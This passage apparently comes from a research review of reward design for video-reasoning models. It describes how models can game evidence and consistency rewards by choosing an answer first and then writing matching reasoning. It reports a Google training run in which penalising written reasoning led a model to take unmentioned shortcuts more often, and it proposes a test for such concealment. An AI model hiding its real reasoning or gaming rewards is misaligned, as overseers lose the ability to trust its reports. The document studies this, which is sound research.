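A common safeguard, used by Video-VER and ASSEMBLE, is to reward evidence only when the answer is right. This stops a model from making up for wrong answers with good citations. However, the model can still choose an answer first and then find citations for it, and it gets no credit for true steps that precede a wrong answer.

Video-R2's gate requires only that the reasoning and the answer agree, so good steps can still earn a reward when the answer is wrong. Adding the gate raised consistency from 77.5% to 81.6%. A stronger reward for consistency raised consistency further but reduced accuracy. A model can pass the gate by choosing an answer and then writing reasoning to match.

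A stricter reward would credit evidence only if hiding it changed the answer. Meng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues ran similar tests after training, but neither group used them in the reward. Using them there would require at least one extra run per response, and it would wrongly penalise a model whenever another part of the video showed the same thing.

### Can training hide how a model reaches its answer?

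In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

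A model can avoid this penalty by leaving something out, but it can't earn a reward for visual evidence that way. To earn a timestamp reward, for example, it has to name a time close to the right one, which it can't do reliably in a long video without some information about where the event happens. Google's result therefore doesn't rule out that these rewards teach models something about finding evidence, and TimeThink's results on other datasets suggest that they do.

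The finding is more relevant to whether the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. A model that answers from a memorized film plot, or guesses from the answer options, could keep doing so and add a well-chosen timestamp. The timestamp would raise its evidence score and make the shortcut harder to notice.

Rewards based on precision also come close to penalising disclosure. If a model mentions a doubtful moment that it relied on, the unmatched claim lowers its score, so it can score higher by still relying on that moment but not mentioning it.

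None of the five video studies tested for this effect. Researchers could test for it by adding a hint about the answer to some questions, then counting how often the model uses the hint without mentioning it. If that happened more often after training with an evidence reward than after training on answers alone, the reward would be making the reasoning look better grounded while leading the model to leave out what it relied on.
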